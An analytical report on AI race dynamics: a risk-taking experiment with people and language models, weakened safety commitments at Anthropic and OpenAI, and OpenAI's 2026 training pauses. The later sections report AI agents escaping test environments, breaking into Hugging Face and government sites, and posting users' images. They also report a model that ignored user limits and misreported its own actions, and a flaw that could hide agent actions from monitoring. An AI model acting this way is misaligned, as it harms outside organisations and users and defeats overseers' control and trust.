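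The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that was only just statistically significant. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

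The rival's previous move was a better predictor. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe move (the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one) were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

Some of this may not be a reaction to the rival. A player who likes the unsafe move may provoke the rival into using it too, and the rival's move will then seem to predict a choice the player would have made anyway. In a more detailed analysis, among players whose own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. When the researchers also allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the figure fell to 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant.

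The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one full step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.3, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when each player's first move was left out. But among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were more likely to make another.

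Players who began with an unsafe move also had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing one later. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were not detectably more likely to make unsafe moves in the race.

### Four simple strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han then tried to reproduce these choices with four strategies. One always plays safe, and another always plays unsafe. The third, "conditionally safe", starts with a safe move and then copies the rival's previous move. The fourth also copies the rival, but starts with an unsafe move.

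The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who sometimes switch to another player's strategy. The chance of switching is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings)),

where β measures how strongly players favour strategies that earn more. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random.

If β is high, the most successful strategy is to always play unsafe at 10% risk, to start unsafe and then copy at 60%, and to be conditionally safe at 90%. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues calculate in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that the simulated players would then make unsafe moves 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players responded far less to the risk. To match them, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β to 0.01, at which a player switches to a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time. That much randomness keeps the predictions fairly close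 to half safe and half unsafe. People's choices were also near that split, so the match is only weak evidence that they used these strategies.

The simulation is more useful for explaining the incentives. Always playing safe does badly even at 90% risk, because a rival can make one unsafe move at the start, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that rival has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

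The conditionally safe strategy does well when the risk is 90% because a player can then score more by letting the other player win. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, it stays half a step behind and loses the race, but keeps about 17 points. The rival wins but can expect only 12 points, because it has a 90% chance of losing everything.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the first experiment, published a study in which language models played the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people over the first five rounds.

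| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

People varied much more than most of the models. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and people used all 11, whereas Claude Opus 5 used only two. A similar average did not always mean similar behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people, but its next move was hard to predict from its rival's last one.

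Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This strategy earns the most for two identical players who always make the same moves, but using it doesn't prove that the model worked out the payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail with only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed its rate of unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points.

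Instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different appetites for risk, the models' choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the least and most risk-loving roles. If a company lets AI agents make development decisions, how much risk they take may therefore depend heavily on the wording of their instructions.

Two small OpenAI models also played in larger groups.

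| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

These results don't show the steady rise in danger that Armstrong's model usually predicts as more teams join. But they are a poor test of that prediction, because each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and the points for each round also changed with the number of players.

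GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, playing unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading. When the researchers told it to be risk-loving, it instead played unsafe less often in last place (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues think this is because unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in front. Human winners also played unsafe more often than losers, so it is hard to tell from the human data how falling behind affects people.

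### From players to companies

The experiment offers some support for the idea that people in a race match a rival's risk-taking, and that this has little to do with how much they enjoy risk. If executives behave the same way, putting cautious people in charge of a lab may help less than hoped. But a player stood to lose only about £2, and people may gamble more casually with that than with a company. This could also explain why players hardly distinguished between a 60% and a 90% risk. On the other hand, a lab's managers may be under far more pressure to win than someone playing a 20-minute game.

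Disasters in the game also affect only the player they happen to, so a player who hangs back can do better by losing the race when the risk is 90%. In Tan's model, a catastrophe hits every firm, so coming second offers no such protection. Real developers might therefore race harder than these players did, or they might be more careful because a disaster would harm other people, but the experiment can't show which.

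Rivals may also cut safety most when they are close together, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) predict for races between countries. Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis could easily miss this pattern, because it tests for a steady change from far behind to far ahead, not for a peak when the players are level.

An unsafe move in the game is always 50% faster, and both players know it. A real lab often can't tell in advance how much time a safety test will take, or whether the test will find a fault that would have delayed the product anyway. The lab may also find a precaution that takes no extra time, which the rules of the game don't allow. But a lab can persuade itself that a shorter test is good enough, whereas players who chose the unsafe move had to press a button marked "UNSAFE".

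The game has no regulators to block a release, no customers to leave after an accident and no employees to object. Players can't talk to each other or agree to slow down. Adding these features would probably make people more careful on the whole, although customers can also push a company to release sooner.

Finally, each player saw the rival's last move and accumulated risk before choosing again. This let caution spread as well as risk-taking, since players were more likely to play safe after their rival had. Companies know much less about their rivals' choices. A lab can read a rival's published safety policy and see when it releases a model, but it rarely learns which tests the rival skipped.

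## Weakened safety commitments and shorter testing at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025–2026

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on the safeguards it requires before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have added terms that depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic has withdrawn its best-known promise.

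### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it could protect them properly, it would "pause the scaling" or delay their release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

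Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

By May 2025, Anthropic had qualified two of its earlier safety commitments. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it still promised to "pause training" if a new model became as capable as one it could not yet secure, but it could avoid the pause by using quicker interim measures that gave the same protection. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

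Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the general pledge to delay. A promise to delay remains only in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
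|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
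| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has not promised to delay anything if several labs are close together in the race and at least one is careless. In Armstrong's model, the risk of disaster is highest when the race is close.

For AI research, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 2.2 had expressed this as roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective training compute in a year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, combining 4.2-fold growth from compute, 2.8-fold from algorithms and threefold from post-training, so two years' growth would be roughly 1,000-fold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI capabilities themselves must improve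 twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

Anthropic said in November that it may soon meet this definition. Even then, the promise about a significant lead would probably not apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no rival was close. OpenAI seems to have had better models in the third quarter and aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The promise about careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, and a single secretive lab could make that evidence impossible to get.

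Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. On 30 November it paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed its next training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But without the old pledge, outsiders can no longer point to a rule that obliges the company to slow down.

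### Promises that changed as they came due

Before it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic had already abandoned a 2023 commitment to define its ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, and explained that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels.

In May 2025, the month those safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the threats they had to protect against. The security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

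Anthropic acknowledges that it rewrote the policy in 2026 before reaching the higher levels, where the requirements would have been hardest to meet. The timing alone doesn't show whether competitive pressure caused the change. A company under such pressure would probably drop promises just before they became hard to keep, but a company acting in good faith might do the same, because companies often discover that a rule is impractical only when they try to apply it.

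### Anthropic's reasons

In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. One was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like.

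Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. SL5, one of RAND's security levels for protecting a model from theft, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will likely require help from the national security community.

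Unclear thresholds do not fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The old policy could therefore handle uncertainty, but it required Anthropic to apply strict safeguards more often, and Anthropic was no longer willing to do that if its rivals did not.

Anthropic openly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Although this argument is based on safety, it leads to the same decision as a purely commercial one.

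Its claim that a careful lab adds little risk when others are careless is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. Terrorists looking for help with a weapon would use the least protected model, so a second, better-protected one would give them little extra. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model adds a separate risk. If a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second model with an independent 10% chance raises the total to 19%.

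Anthropic's critics and defenders agree on much of what changed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the researchers' first reaction as rather negative. But the researchers stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, though it did give up its commitment to have stronger ones in time. For example, Anthropic thinks the industry should have security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could help skilled teams make new biological weapons, but it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

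In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defends it partly by arguing that some old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The employee had been pushing for the change for about a year, so political or commercial events in early 2026 can't fully explain it.

Competition is the best-supported of the possible causes, because Anthropic names it as the reason. Cost is hard to separate from competition, since safeguards are less of a burden if every lab must pay for them. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, although it expected them to require 5–10% of its employees.

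If a law eased the pressure by binding every leading lab and Anthropic then restored the pledge, that would support its account. Commercial motives would look more important if the company gained a clear lead and still found reasons not to delay.

### Reports and goals in place of the pledge

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish more. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. The report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the separate trust that elects most of the board must both approve.

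Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets safety goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search those records for threats. Anthropic grades its own progress and calls these public goals, not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it missed them.

External review may be the most useful addition, but at first Anthropic required it only when a report both covered a highly capable model and left out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. In April the company gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

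These reports could make it harder to hide a danger, but they do not force Anthropic to act on it. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that openness can also put pressure on competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. He accepts that a commercial "race to the bottom" is "very real" but thinks this pressure can counteract it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his view. The pressure may work less well for promises like the pause, which require a far greater sacrifice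 from a lab than publishing a document does.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, requires a model that reaches the "High" danger threshold to have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

OpenAI added an exception in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It "may adjust" its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

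Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, as did OpenAI's decision to make testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against the risk that two labs with such clauses would keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If a rival's safeguards rated 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rated 8, OpenAI could drop to 3. A rival with the same clause could not then use it to go lower, because OpenAI would still be more careful. However, a single reckless lab could lead the others to lower their safeguards most of the way to its own level. OpenAI itself would also judge whether the overall risk had grown.

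On paper, this is narrower than Anthropic's change. OpenAI's requirements remain in force until a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic makes no general promise to delay. But OpenAI's exception matters less if its requirements are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

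About 16 months later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework when its Astra model approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated back to 2023, and that OpenAI denied that the only reason for the rewrite was that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

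On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The paper argued that a lab should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described research sandboxes and close monitoring of models in internal use. It is unclear whether the new framework will keep the clause about rivals.

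OpenAI's practices at least became stricter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, its new monitoring requires about 20% more compute. If that applied to all its experiments, OpenAI could do about a sixth less research with the same chips. By the formula Tadepalli used, software progress would then be about 8% slower, a loss of roughly one month a year. A lab that cared only about speed would not choose this, although OpenAI may have feared that another breach would do it more harm than the slowdown.

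### From six months of testing to less than a week

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week for safety checks, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The comparison probably overstates the reduction, because the o3 figure is the shortest time any tester had, not the whole period in which OpenAI tested the model, but testers with only a few days still couldn't run longer experiments.

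The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development but had not abandoned human testing.

Automation and competition can both help explain shorter testing. If automated tests reduce six months of work to one week, a lab can use the time it saves to look for subtler problems or to release the model earlier. Competition gives the lab a reason to choose the earlier release.

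That reason has become stronger as progress has accelerated. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later. If a lab released models at that pace but tested each for six months, its customers would always be about two models behind. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 89 days. At that rate, a rival that tested for only a week could offer a model that handles tasks almost four times as long.

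A looser rule can sometimes improve testing. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of safety tests three days late, and then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But models can improve a good deal in six months.

By 2026 there was better evidence that automation can replace some human testing. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. It aimed to match or beat the combined results of outsiders who were offered rewards for finding such gaps between April and September. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, and the comparison covers only one kind of safeguard. Automation also can't shorten a trial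 much when people have to carry out laboratory work.

In its published time limits for 2026, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, and since November it has planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. These limits don't cover how long testers had with each model before release, so they can't be compared directly with the week for o3.

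If better tools explain the shorter testing, labs should find as many problems before release as they used to, and testers given an extra month should find little more. If competition explains it, testing should be shortest when a rival is about to release a model, and a larger number of serious faults should be discovered after release. Outsiders could check which explanation fits better if labs published when testers received the final version of each model, how long they had, and when they found each serious fault.

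## OpenAI's paused training and shelved model, July–September 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, held back its largest run for weeks, and cancelled a model it had planned to release. This shows that a lab can stop even during a race. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at the time, so falling behind could have been especially damaging.

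### The breach, the first pause and Astra

In July, during internal tests of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, as it recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

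Much other work continued or soon resumed. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it checked research projects one by one before restarting them and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Work on customer products never stopped, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On 7 August OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but said from the start that it would still release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

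OpenAI's largest RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

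Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests. It refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. A model that behaves well in one such test may not do so in another. OpenAI also credits research that began long before the breach, so the pause can't explain the whole improvement.

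### The second pause and the cancelled model

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. On about 20 September OpenAI paused training again, and this time it also stopped evaluating its most capable models with tools or using them that way internally. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

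Three days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was worse at staying within the limits users set, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. The improvement and the faults may be connected, because an agent that gets past more obstacles will also get past some that people put there on purpose. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of "a trade-off".

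OpenAI planned to keep the base model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further with RL that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The day after the cancellation, while the training pause was still in force, it released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and cut off the models' internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting, so the pause had a practical security benefit.

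Outsiders have not confirmed that the systems are now secure. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

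On 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model that OpenAI has rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

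### How much time and money the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed, so the delays below are estimates.

| Decision | Dates | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of RL on models meant for release | Two weeks after the breach | 2 weeks |
| Hold on the largest RL run | Until 28 August | Up to 5½ weeks |
| Later release of GPT-6 Astra | Released from 3 September | 2–6 weeks |
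| Second, wider pause | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | 2½–7 weeks |

The estimate for the largest run counts from 20 July, so the delay was shorter if the run was due to start later. For Astra's release, the low figure is the length of the RL pause, which covered some of Astra's training. The high figure is the whole period from 20 July to 3 September. The last estimate depends on which day in October OpenAI meant. The delays overlap, so adding them up would count some weeks twice.

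OpenAI lost about 25 days of RL on the models it meant to release, and up to 50 days on its largest run. If it then resumed its old pace, the pauses alone would delay AGI at OpenAI by about seven weeks at most. That is much shorter than the delays of several years that Whitfill and colleagues calculated for a lasting slowdown in compute. Other labs were still training, so the first AGI might not come any later.

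Customers would barely have noticed a change in the pace of releases. GPT-6 Astra came nearly two months after the general release of GPT-5.6, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later.

The financial cost is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 was $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so that estimate is less than one day's spending. Leaving all of that compute idle for two weeks would have wasted about $345 million. The real loss was probably much smaller, because only some projects stopped, and chips were so scarce that OpenAI could have used idle ones to serve customers.

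The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. If it covered all of the company's experiments, OpenAI would lose about a month of software progress every year, whereas the two-week pause was a one-time loss.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause like OpenAI's if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. This was narrower than OpenAI's pause, since Anthropic could continue other training.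 Anthropic's pause of 30 November was more drastic, because it covered both releases and the next training run.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said publicly in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat, which reported his remarks, interpreted them as meaning that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Delaying one release is easier than pausing training, because a company can keep developing its next model while it fixes the current one.

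OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed before OpenAI had a replacement ready. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives their scores on an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests.

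| Model | Index score, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 57 |

Until 17 November, the best Astra model OpenAI sold was behind both rivals' models on this index. Without the cancellation, OpenAI might have been level with them or ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra closed most of the gap, and OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model beats Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. The pauses may have kept OpenAI from leading for some weeks, but it remained competitive.

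### Did safety come before speed?

OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about racing. Tan predicted that smaller disasters would not slow the race, but the breach did slow OpenAI. The company also slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though neither model was known to have done harm outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, before the first training pause, the company suspended internal access to another model, built for long tasks, after seeing failures that its tests had missed.

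A sceptic would answer that the big pause came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. An internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious that access was. Training continued for almost two months after the first signs. The pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI kept expanding during it. The company announced in its newsletter *Pacing our model development* that it was joining an 8-gigawatt data-centre project in Ohio. Altman still expected the company to have a system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*.

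The sceptic is right that the pauses were short, but a short pause can be enough if engineers can find and fix the fault. OpenAI made fixes before restarting, which weakens the sceptical case. The events don't show whether OpenAI would stop for six months or a year if a problem took that long to solve. Armstrong's model gives a reason to doubt that it would, since OpenAI's lead in 2026 was weeks or months at best.

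### Why OpenAI stopped

The agents had compromised OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and any company would take compromised systems offline. That explains the first days of the first pause, but it hardly explains why OpenAI held back its largest run until 28 August.

OpenAI's leaders also seem to have believed that the danger was real. The company called the breach a "warning shot", and in September described the first pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop when it could not make a system safe. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters at Astra's launch that the company must be willing to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Such statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August is stronger evidence, because outsiders could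 not have known how capable the unreleased model was, and OpenAI could have kept quiet about it. However, the company was under close scrutiny after the breach, and a second accident would have been far more damaging.

The most likely commercial reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was concern about how customers would react. Its faults were the kind customers notice, so OpenAI had a reason to fix them even if it cared only about sales. OpenAI had also found more than 50 cases in which its agents posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. Waiting cost the company less than usual, because it already had more demand for Astra than it could serve.

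Fear of liability probably influenced OpenAI's decisions. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June, before the breach, so the breach did not prompt the suit. He later asked a court to restrict OpenAI's new models until outsiders had checked them. Alabama opened an investigation in late August, after the two-week pause had ended, so the investigation did not prompt the pause. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue.

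Federal pressure on OpenAI was mixed. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the week OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but President Trump was telling reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the August delay. No federal agency is known to have ordered any of the pauses, though OpenAI may have hoped to avoid stricter rules by acting first.

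There is little public evidence that pressure from staff caused the pauses. OpenAI moved employees to security and safety work after the breach, but managers made that decision. The employees who saw the warning signs in May did not get training stopped.

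## Calls to slow down together and the White House Accord

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its pauses, so its restraint did little to slow the industry. Many people at the leading labs wanted a way to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked Washington for a way to slow AI and had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

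The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than is technically possible. The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signatories did not ask for a pause. They wanted the world to be able to slow down later if it had to, so signing did not commit anyone to slow down in 2026. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, and thezvi quotes the company as believing that pacing may become necessary "at some point in the future".

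At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. Their answers don't quite fit the comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount the exchange and show that when the danger is large compared with the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops as well. The problem is then one of coordination. Still, an executive gives up little by promising a pause that depends on everyone else.

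### Amodei's plan and the replies

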